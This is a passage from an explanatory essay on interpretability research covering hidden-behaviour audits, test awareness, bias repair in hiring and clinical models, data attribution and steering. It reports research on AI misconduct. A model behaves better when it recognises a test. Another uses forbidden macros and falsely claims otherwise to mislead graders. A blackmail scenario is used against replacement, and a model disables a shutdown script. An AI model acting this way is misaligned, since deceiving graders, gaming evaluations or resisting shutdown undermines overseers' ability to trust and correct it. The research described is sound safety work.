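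A single planted fault is a narrow test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Direct questions did not get any of the models to disclose its behaviour. The researchers had an AI agent investigate the models with various tools. The most effective tools used other language models to write many different prompts for the model under investigation. These tools work from outside the model, without access to its activations.

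The agents' success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Agents found it more easily when the model had learned it from invented documents than from examples of the behaviour, and additional training against confessing made it harder still to find. Marks and colleagues planted their hidden objective partly through invented documents, so their teams' success may overstate how well the same methods would find other faults.

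### Internal signals before a release

AI companies also use these methods on models they are about to release, and report the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. A recurring problem is that a model may recognise a safety test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, cites Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. Anthropic's researchers found directions in the model's activations related to being tested. When they suppressed these directions, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests, which showed that its good results had depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

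That model often wrote that it suspected a test, so a reader of its output could have had the same worry. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for suspicions that Claude Opus 4.6 had not written down. They translated activations at 50 random points in each response into descriptions, and counted the response as aware if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output.

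They used ordinary coding sessions for comparison, where 2 of 50 responses (4%) counted as aware. With such a small sample, the true rate could be as high as about 14%, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence by itself. The researchers got better evidence by changing the conditions. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11. Measured awareness also rose when they strengthened directions related to being tested, and fell when they weakened them.

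In one evaluation, though, the output showed that the model suspected a test more often than the descriptions did. The evaluation tested whether the model would resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The descriptions apparently did worse because they covered only 50 random points in a response of several thousand tokens, and so usually missed the relevant passage. An auditor could also ask the model afterwards whether the conversation had been a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work, but the model could then reason its way to a suspicion that it didn't have earlier, or answer dishonestly.

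In other cases, testing from outside exposed a fault and the descriptions helped to explain it. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka, which looked like the cue. This led the researchers to suspect training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. They searched the data and found such examples.

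In another test, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result, although the omission could look like deception. A separate method, which traces how sparse autoencoder features influence the output, supported the descriptions.

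In a more troubling example from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model's instructions forbade macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program saying it had used none. A careful reader of the program could have caught the false statement. But the descriptions also suggested a motive, because they referred to misleading whoever graded the work, which the model's written output never mentioned.

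### Gender and race in clinical models

Most of these audits concern misbehaviour by the model. In 2025, Hiba Ahsan and colleagues studied a fault closer to the bank's. They searched language models for the activations that represent a patient's gender and race in clinical tasks. The representation of gender was concentrated in the middle layers. By patching activations there, they could change the gender of patients in case descriptions the model wrote and its estimate of a patient's risk of depression. The representation of race was more spread out, and patching had less effect on it.

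External tests had already shown that language models have such biases, and a hospital could measure how gender affects depression estimates by changing "woman" to "man" in its records. Patching also shows where the gender information is, which matters mostly to someone who wants to repair the model. It can't show that the estimates are wrong, because depression is more common among women and a doctor might also take gender into account.

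In a second study from the same year, Ahsan and Wallace made better use of an internal method by using it to find something to test. They found a sparse autoencoder feature that responded to mentions of Black people and also to words such as "incarceration". Strengthening the feature made the model rate patients as more likely to become belligerent. Few testers would have thought to check belligerence, but once they know about the link, they can change the patient's race in ordinary records and compare the results.

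### How much of a network can people read?

For years, researchers believed that single neurons, the smallest units of a network, were mostly impossible to interpret. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons.

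In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire who had helped to develop that view, argued that the field had misread the evidence. The neuron for cats and cars responds to V-shaped outlines, which both have. Cammarata thinks most neurons have one central concept and add related ones during training. One example, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, is a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

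Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. For the much older GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, while in 2023 Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's neurons.

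The increase from 1.7% to 90% is partly due to a change of definition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that the old figure counted neurons for which GPT-4 could write a short explanation that captured more than half of the variation in their activity. Only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons passed. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that test if the short explanation doesn't predict how strongly the neuron responds to each text. The newsletter therefore warns against comparing the two figures directly, though it considers the work a real advance.

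Nanda was less enthusiastic, calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Nanda thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still mix concepts. Another objection is that neurons work together, so a neuron for pointed objects may look harmless but form part of a dangerous plan when active alongside a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups.

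Cammarata expects the work to get easier over time, as in a crossword, because each neuron understood limits what its neighbours can mean. If so, reading a whole network might be easier than finding one vague concept such as deception among a mass of unexplained neurons. He calls the audit of Qwen3-32B preliminary, and says it is highly speculative that this work could be most of what the field needs. Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field at Anthropic, has said the outcome could be much worse, with a large part of these networks being "effectively unobservable dark matter" (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*).

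The largest research teams have meanwhile narrowed their goals. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving specific safety problems and measuring its progress on them. Anthropic's team followed a year later. It used to aim to explain a network's mechanisms in full, and now favours work that is likely to help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

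One reason is that the original goal is difficult, but Lindsey also describes a growing need for existing tools. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this. Reading a model's output is also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translated activations, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

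Newer methods are improving quickly, but their results still depend on design details. The Jacobian lens, for example, reads concepts from a model's middle layers by averaging over many positions in a large body of text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some positions had corrupted the average, and that discarding the worst groups of activations made the lens more reliable at showing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

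### Why a clean audit proves less than a discovery

An auditor who suspects that the bank's model uses postcodes can prove it with one good experiment. They can change the postcode in a few hundred applications, see the refusals rise, and patch the activation responsible. The experiment is valid even if they understand almost nothing else about the network, or if the clue came from a description full of invented details.

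To show that the model has no hidden fault, the auditor would have to rule out every way one could arise. An autoencoder with an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variation in just a single layer's activations unexplained. If 30% of GPT-2 XL's neurons have no single clear meaning, about 92,000 could still contain something unexpected. Even understanding every neuron would not be enough if Nanda is right about combinations.

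A clean audit is still evidence, and its strength depends on how often the audit would have caught a fault. Suppose that one model in five has a serious hidden fault, and that an audit detects 80% of the faulty models and wrongly accuses 5% of the sound ones. If it finds nothing, the probability that the model is faulty falls from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 5%

But if the audit would detect 20% of faulty models, the probability falls only to about 17%. Auditors can measure the detection rate on planted faults, as Sheshadri and colleagues do, but nobody knows how closely planted faults resemble faults that arise by accident. The rate of false accusations matters too, but an experiment with one faulty model, like that of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, can't measure it.

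No current method can certify that the bank's model is free of hidden biases, but the bank can test for a specific one without looking inside the model. It can submit several thousand pairs of applications that differ only in postcode and check whether the postcode changes the refusal rate by more than, say, one percentage point.

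## Does understanding a model help to improve it?

If a test shows that postcodes raise the refusal rate, the bank will want to remove the effect. It can start by telling the model to ignore postcodes. If that fails, a developer with access to the weights can try to remove the postcode information inside the network, or look for the training examples that taught the model to use it. A study of hiring shows how instructions can fail and what an internal repair can do.

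### When instructions against bias fail

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models which applicants for IT jobs to interview. They presented the same real résumés with names and pronouns that suggested the applicant was Black or white and male or female. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement of fair hiring principles.

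The warnings worked when the prompt was simple. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In Mistral Small, an open model, the gap in interview rates between Black and white applicants grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures are averages over the four warnings. The largest such average in the study was 12 points, and the gap reached 15 for particular combinations of model, job details and warning. The gaps consistently favoured Black applicants and women. They remained about as large without the phrases about diversity in Meta's description, which Karvonen and Marks had suspected were responsible.

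When the commercial models had to write a short chain of thought before deciding, the gap disappeared. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the reasoning. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet, reasoning at length, changed its decision when the applicant's apparent identity changed. They again found no mention of race or gender. In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" on the grounds that skills from a military career were transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mainly military.

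### Moving activations to a midpoint

The repair starts from a concept direction, the difference between two groups' average activations. Karvonen and Marks calculated it from invented cases that differed in the person's race or gender. They divided each number in the difference by how much it normally varies, so that a few very large numbers wouldn't dominate, then scaled the result to a length of 1 to get the direction u.

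The projection of an activation v on u, written v·u, measures how far v lies along that direction. If r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' average activations, the midpoint of their projections is

b = ½ (r₁·u + r₂·u)

and the repair replaces each activation v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

Suppose the average projection is 3 for one group and 1 for the other, so b is 2. The formula lowers a projection of 3 to 2 and raises a projection of 1 to 2. If activations had only two numbers and u were (1, 0), then (3, 5) and (1, 5) would both become (2, 5). An activation of (1, 4) would become (2, 4), so the second number, which might represent experience, would still distinguish between applicants.

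Karvonen and Marks make this change for race and gender at every layer and every token each time the model runs, without altering its weights. They first tried setting the projection to zero. In the example, zero lies outside the range between the two groups, so the network would rarely produce such an activation on its own. Setting the projection to zero worked for two of the models but left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

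With the midpoint, the remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. To measure the cost in general ability, Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects:

| Model | MMLU score before and after | Applicants accepted before and after, with realistic details |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% → 79.82% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% → 75.19% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
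| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% → 76.18% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% → 69.48% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that is unlikely to explain the whole 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. Even if race and gender had each produced an average gap of 12 points, raising everyone to the rate of the most favoured group would have added only about 12 points to the average. The edit probably also made this model more lenient in general. An employer would need to check for greater leniency, because equal treatment of two groups doesn't show that the model is choosing the right people.

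The edit also worked on résumés that contained no names but mentioned a college. Without it, models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Deleting names would not have removed this gap, because a college can also hint at an applicant's race. The edit greatly reduced it, although Karvonen and Marks had not used colleges to find the direction.

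They could edit only the four models in the table, because the method requires access to activations. A bank that rents a model would have to ask the supplier to make the edit. The study also covered only two racial groups and two genders, and didn't compare the edit with fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). Other internal repairs have been less successful. Karvonen and Marks cite an attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025) that removed about half the racial bias in two smaller models and worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed.

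This repair required little understanding of the model. Karvonen and Marks had to suspect in advance that the model was biased by race and gender, and to know that a network tends to represent such concepts along directions. They didn't need to know how an applicant's race affected the model's decision, and they still can't say why a company description brings out the bias.

Postcodes might be harder to handle. People in poor districts tend to have lower incomes, so a direction for the district's wealth could also carry information about the applicant's income. Moving every applicant to the midpoint might then remove information that the bank has good reason to consider.

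### Tracing a fault to the training data

Editing activations leaves the cause of a fault in place. Developers can also look for the training examples responsible, change or remove them, and train the model again. One way to find them is an influence function, which estimates how a model's performance would change if training gave slightly more weight to one example, z:

influence of z = −∇J · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

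Here ∇J is the change in the weights that would improve performance fastest, and ∇ℓ(z) is the change that would increase the model's error on z fastest. The minus sign is there because training on z moves the weights in the opposite direction to ∇ℓ(z). H describes how sharply the total training error rises as the weights move, and so how strongly the other examples constrain them. If the result is negative, z probably makes performance worse.

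Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, used this method on robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. One robot had to pull a book from a shelf, sideways if nothing lay on top of it and upwards otherwise. Sideways pulls were more common in demonstrations with a white background, so the robot often pulled sideways when the background was white, even if another book lay on top, and that book fell. Agia and colleagues used the influence scores to choose a better-balanced set of demonstrations and trained a second robot on it. In only 25 attempts each, the first robot succeeded 11 times (44%) and the second 21 times (84%).

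Removing data doesn't always help. In one simulated task, leaving out almost any demonstration made the robot perform worse, while in another, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance.

The real robots learned from no more than 160 demonstrations per task. Influence is harder to estimate for language models. According to *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), each example's effect is spread so thinly over the model's many weights that it is hard to distinguish from noise. Some researchers therefore compare activations instead.

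Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, did this with OLMo 2 7B, a language model whose training data is public. In one stage of training, its developers used 378,341 pairs of responses to teach it to prefer one response in each pair. Afterwards, it sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

For each pair, Xiao and Aranguri subtracted the average activation for the rejected response from the average for the preferred one. They calculated a similar difference between harmful and harmless replies to test prompts, then ranked the training pairs by how closely the two differences pointed in the same direction. Many of the top pairs contained a mistake: they marked compliance with a harmful request as better than refusal. GPT-4o had graded the responses. Xiao and Aranguri changed 30,000 pairs at a time and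 retrained the model:

| Change to the training data | Harmful replies | Score on school maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63% | 72.5% |
| Remove random pairs | 6.67% | 72.0% |
| Remove pairs that a language model judged to favour toxic responses | 3.61% | 72.9% |
| Remove the pairs ranked highest by activations | 2.86% | 72.9% |
| Reverse the preference in random pairs | 4.96% | 68.5% |
| Reverse the preference in the pairs ranked highest by activations | 1.66% | 68.2% |

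Reversing preferences reduced harmful replies the most but lowered the maths score. Reversing random pairs lowered the maths score by a similar amount and also reduced harmful replies, so part of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right pairs.

Having a language model judge the responses worked nearly as well as comparing activations. When Xiao and Aranguri removed only the 3,000 pairs that the judge rated worst, harmful replies fell to 3.48%. Ranking all the pairs cost about $500 with the judge and $30 with activations. Activations had also helped to reveal the fault. Xiao and Aranguri had grouped prompts and training pairs with similar activation differences, without specifying what they were looking for, and one group contained harmful requests that the model had started to obey. A person still had to look through the groups and recognise the problem.

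Reading the data can't help if the text shows no trace of the fault. In subliminal learning, a model that has learned to prefer dogs writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists starts to prefer dogs too. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues tested whether three attribution methods could find the numbers responsible (*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, 2026). When one model preferred dogs, the 10% of tokens that the best method ranked highest had as much effect as the full dataset. The ranking was much less reliable when the same model preferred elephants. Ranking whole lists instead of single tokens had almost no effect in another model, except for dogs. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for these differences, so a developer would have to check by retraining each time.

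Developers could catch some faults before training by using persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers and others introduced in 2025. These are directions in activation space for character traits such as excessive flattery or a tendency to make things up. According to Xiao and Aranguri, the position of training data along these directions correlated strongly with how training on that data changed a model's character. A developer can therefore screen the data in advance, but has to decide which traits to look for.

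### Simple methods are hard to beat

Changing a model's activations to push its output towards or away from a concept is called steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with simpler ways of controlling a model. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to make two small Gemma models bring each one into answers to unrelated requests. A language model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the request and for fluent writing. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

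score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, but a zero in any category makes the overall score 0, as when a fluent answer ignores the concept.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods detected a concept in a text. The detection score is the probability that a method rates a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

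| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning (three versions) | 0.615 to 0.741 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a new internal method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Classifier trained on activations | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Asking the model to mention the concept worked best. The classifier was among the best methods for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering, so a direction that detects a concept may do little to control it.

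Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, give an example of why. Using a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, they found two features that responded to the word "green". Weakening one made the model say that grass was red. Weakening the other didn't change the answer, because it mostly influenced features for the numerical codes programmers use for colours. Weakening it did change the answer to a question about the code for green. Goel and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.7 predict which of several similar features would affect an answer. When they gave it a list of the later features that each one influenced, as well as the usual descriptions, its average ranking of the right feature improved from 0.446 to 0.355, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They tried this on only ten groups of features.

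Knowledge of how networks represent concepts can also lead to better methods. Wu and colleagues designed ReFT-r1 assuming that a concept lies along a single direction, and trained that direction to both detect and steer the concept. It steered more than twice as well as the difference between averages, and on the smaller model it sometimes came close to prompting. On the larger model it fell far behind because prompting improved much more with size.

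Sparse autoencoders did better in a later comparison. Wu and colleagues had used automatically written labels for the features, which they acknowledged were often poor. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead matched features to the topic tags that people had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and chose the steering strength separately for each feature. With several sets of tags, their features scored about as well as one of the fine-tuning methods in AxBench, but below prompting.

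But Jørgensen and Hansen selected the features that best matched their tags, while Wu and colleagues had to use a given list of concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new tags, perhaps because "baseball" is easier to write about than a vague automatic label. Fine-tuning might have scored higher too, but Jørgensen and Hansen reused its old score. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model, and think it is more useful in research than in products.

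Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reached a similar view of sparse autoencoders. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler methods work better once researchers know which concept they want to detect or change.

AxBench is consistent with the hiring study because the tasks are different. A model can easily follow an instruction to mention a bridge, and anyone can see whether it has. An instruction not to let race affect a decision is harder to follow, and nobody can tell from a single answer whether the model has followed it. Prompting was the best way to add a topic, but it was unreliable for removing an influence such as race. Fine-tuning remains a serious alternative to the edit in hiring, since nobody has compared the two there.

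### When a check becomes a target

A developer who has found a direction for poor districts might want to use it in training, by rewarding the model whenever its activations show little sign of the district. The reward could ruin the measurement. Suppose that a poor postcode adds 2 to the projection on u and raises the refusal rate by 30 percentage points. Training could have either of these results:

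| | Effect of postcode on u | Effect on another direction, w | Increase in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 0 | 30 points |
| The model loses the information | 0 | 0 | 0 points |
| The information moves to w | 0 | 2 | 30 points |

A probe that measures only u can't distinguish the last two rows, and the reward is the same for both. If other parts of the training reward the model for matching the bank's old decisions, and those decisions depended on postcodes, the model would get a higher total reward by moving the postcode information than by losing it. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training adjusts billions of weights in whatever way raises the total reward.

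This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it, and it can affect research as well as training. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the essay in which Nanda's team explained its change of direction, imagines a lie detector that only works when a model writes something like "I should lie now". Researchers could improve it until it scored perfectly on a set of such lies, and it would still miss a model that lied more carefully. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the essay, sees this as the risk present throughout the team's approach.

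The hiring repair also prevents a probe along u from detecting bias. It gives every activation the same projection on u, so the probe would find no difference between groups even if the decisions were still biased. Karvonen and Marks avoided this problem by measuring interview rates. The edit involves no training, so the model can't adapt to it. But if an employer later trained the edited model on biased decisions, the model might learn to use race through a different direction.

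The bank should therefore keep at least one test that it doesn't use to repair the model. For example, it could use the probe to guide training, then judge the result with pairs of applications that have different postcodes. If it keeps adjusting the model until those pairs show no gap, it will need new pairs.

### Should the research aim to be useful?

Sparse autoencoders are at the centre of a dispute over what interpretability research is for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team writes that it spent much of 2024 trying to make them reconstruct activations more accurately. The team reduced the error but couldn't say what a smaller error would allow anyone to do. It learned more from trying autoencoders on specific tasks, where they often did worse than simpler tools.

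The team now recommends choosing a measurable task that stands in for a larger safety goal, and trying the easiest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers investigated by reading its chain of thought, without needing to look inside the network. The chain of thought suggested that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, although its behaviour had looked like self-preservation. When the researchers told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

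Nanda's team still allows exploratory projects driven by curiosity, but aims to check after about two weeks whether they are making progress. It also expects the researchers to show eventually that their discovery helps with some measurable task.

David Bau, who leads a research lab in the field, replied at a workshop that same month with *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). He compares interpretability to glassmaking in Venice around 1600, when craftsmen were making spectacles to help people read. In 1609 Galileo used Venetian glass to build a telescope. He showed the city's senators that it could reveal distant ships, and they doubled his salary. Then, for no practical reason, he pointed it at the sky and discovered the moons of Jupiter. Bau argues that AI is a similar opportunity because it is a second example of intelligence, and one we can take apart. He thinks researchers should use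 it to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if the answers have no obvious use.

Bau isn't against practical work, and thinks helping people understand more in a world full of AI matters most. One reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he had long been working on the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the essay to mention Galileo's interest in whether the Earth orbits the Sun.

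Nanda's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. But the team thinks researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work, so the next person to enter the field will probably do more good with a practical project. A reader of the team's essay replied that the greatest discoveries are the hardest to justify in advance, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that if researchers always have to beat simpler methods, only work that scores well will survive, whether or not it leads to understanding.

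The evidence from successful projects is mixed. Karvonen and Marks judged their repair by its effect on interview rates, as Nanda's team would recommend. But they took the formula for the repair from a study of why language models refuse requests, and the idea of erasing a concept from a network goes back to earlier research on how simpler models represent words. The example of useful research that Nanda's team likes best, in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, came from a group that works more freely. Jack Lindsey, who leads that group, finds measurable tasks helpful for confirming a result at the end but not especially helpful along the way.

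Nanda's team also thinks that AI with human-level abilities across most tasks may arrive fairly soon, which would leave few years for basic research to become useful. The team concedes that people who expect such AI to be very different from today's language models have more reason to favour basic science, but it doubts that anyone can easily predict which findings would still apply.

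## Can a model's workings teach scientists something new?

Galileo used his telescope to learn about the sky, not about lenses. Some scientists hope to use neural networks in a similar way. They train a network on data about cells or diseases, then examine it to learn something about the cells or diseases themselves. Their hope rests on an argument in three steps:

1. The model predicts well, so it has captured a regularity.
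2. Researchers can read this regularity from the model's workings.
3. What they read is true of the world.

Most of the systems in this research aren't language models, although several have the same transformer design:

| System | What it learned from | Language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit model | Positions of simulated planets | No, but a transformer |
| AlphaZero | Games of chess against itself | No |
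| scGPT | Gene activity in human cells | No, but a transformer |
| Pleiades | Human DNA and its chemical marks | No |
| Knot network | Measurements of mathematical knots | No |
| Centaur | Text, then people's choices in psychology experiments | Yes |
| Claude Fable | Mainly text | Yes |

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses. Astronomers could then predict orbits accurately, but they didn't know why the orbits had this shape. Isaac Newton later explained it by a force between the sun and each planet:

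F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

With Newton's law, we can also predict what would happen in situations nobody has observed, such as the sun suddenly losing half its mass. A planet on a circular orbit of radius r around a sun of mass M moves at √(GM/r). The escape speed at that distance from a star of mass M/2 is √(2G(M/2)/r), which is the same, so the planet would leave and never return. Somebody who knew only the shapes of past orbits couldn't have worked this out.

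In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different simulated solar system. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

The researchers then trained the model further on examples of the force on a planet and had it predict the force in other cases. They used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all nonsense. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), leaves out distance. The search itself worked, since it recovered Newton's law in all five samples from the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions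 and velocities.

In another test, Vafa and colleagues trained copies of the model on 100 small datasets whose answers depended only on the planets' masses, positions and velocities. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should give similar answers for two orbits when these quantities are similar. This model often gave similar answers for very different orbits and different answers for similar ones.

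The same team also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. The team gave each model a planet's path and the force at 10 of 450 moments, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other moments were poor, although their training data included plenty of physics. The test covered only five solar systems.

An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such models instead learn what they need for prediction. Vafa and colleagues trained models on lists of moves, then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed the same next moves as the true board. The models had been trained to predict the next move, which didn't require knowing the whole board.

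Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the design of the orbit model was at fault. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the model had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the model could see. Two are enough in principle, because over a short time Δt

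r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²

where r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which depends on the force. A model that sees only two positions therefore has to work out something like the force. A model that sees 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to find out how well they could read each quantity from the activations:

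| Past positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model that saw 100 positions made the better predictions, so a scientist who chose a model by accuracy alone would have ended up with Kepler's ellipses instead of Newton's force. High accuracy shows that a model has captured some regularity, but that regularity may not be the one that explains the data.

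The experiment is not an example of discovery either. Liu and colleagues limited the model to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, and they acknowledge that probing requires researchers to know what to look for.

### Teaching new ideas to chess grandmasters

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and was trained without human games. McGrath and colleagues still found, in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), that they could read many human chess concepts from the network's activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Oxford found a way to look for concepts that people don't yet have.

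They compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse ones it had considered. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activation after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ the activation after t moves of a worse one. They looked for a direction v such that

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

and, among all such directions, chose the one whose numbers have the smallest total size. This tends to make most of the numbers zero, which keeps irrelevant information out. The result represents something that AlphaZero's plan increases or preserves, though nobody has to know what it is. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.)

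Schut and colleagues kept a direction only if it passed two tests. First, another AI player had to get better at positions involving the concept after training on examples of it. Second, the direction had to contain information that was present in the activations for AlphaZero's games but missing from those for human games. The team then found positions that illustrated each concept and turned them into puzzles.

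Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tried to solve a set of puzzles. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives their scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
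|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first put it on a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it to the sensible one. The advanced pawn exposed Black's king and let White sacrifice the queen later. The grandmaster called the idea clever. They had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions, but solved two of four new ones afterwards.

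Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but one by only a single puzzle. The study describes no comparison group, so the new puzzles may have been easier. Answers counted as correct if they matched what AlphaZero would play, so the grandmasters may have become better at guessing its style without learning the particular concepts. To rule this out, another group could have studied AlphaZero's moves in positions unrelated to the concepts.

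The grandmasters did not learn every concept. One solved a puzzle about giving up a pawn to gain space, but missed a later one on the same theme. Schut and colleagues also found that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

It is unusually easy to learn about chess by studying a chess model, because the rules completely define the game. AlphaZero also plays better than any person, so its choices are good evidence of what works. Biologists have no comparable evidence that a model represents a cell correctly.

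### Blood cells and Alzheimer's disease

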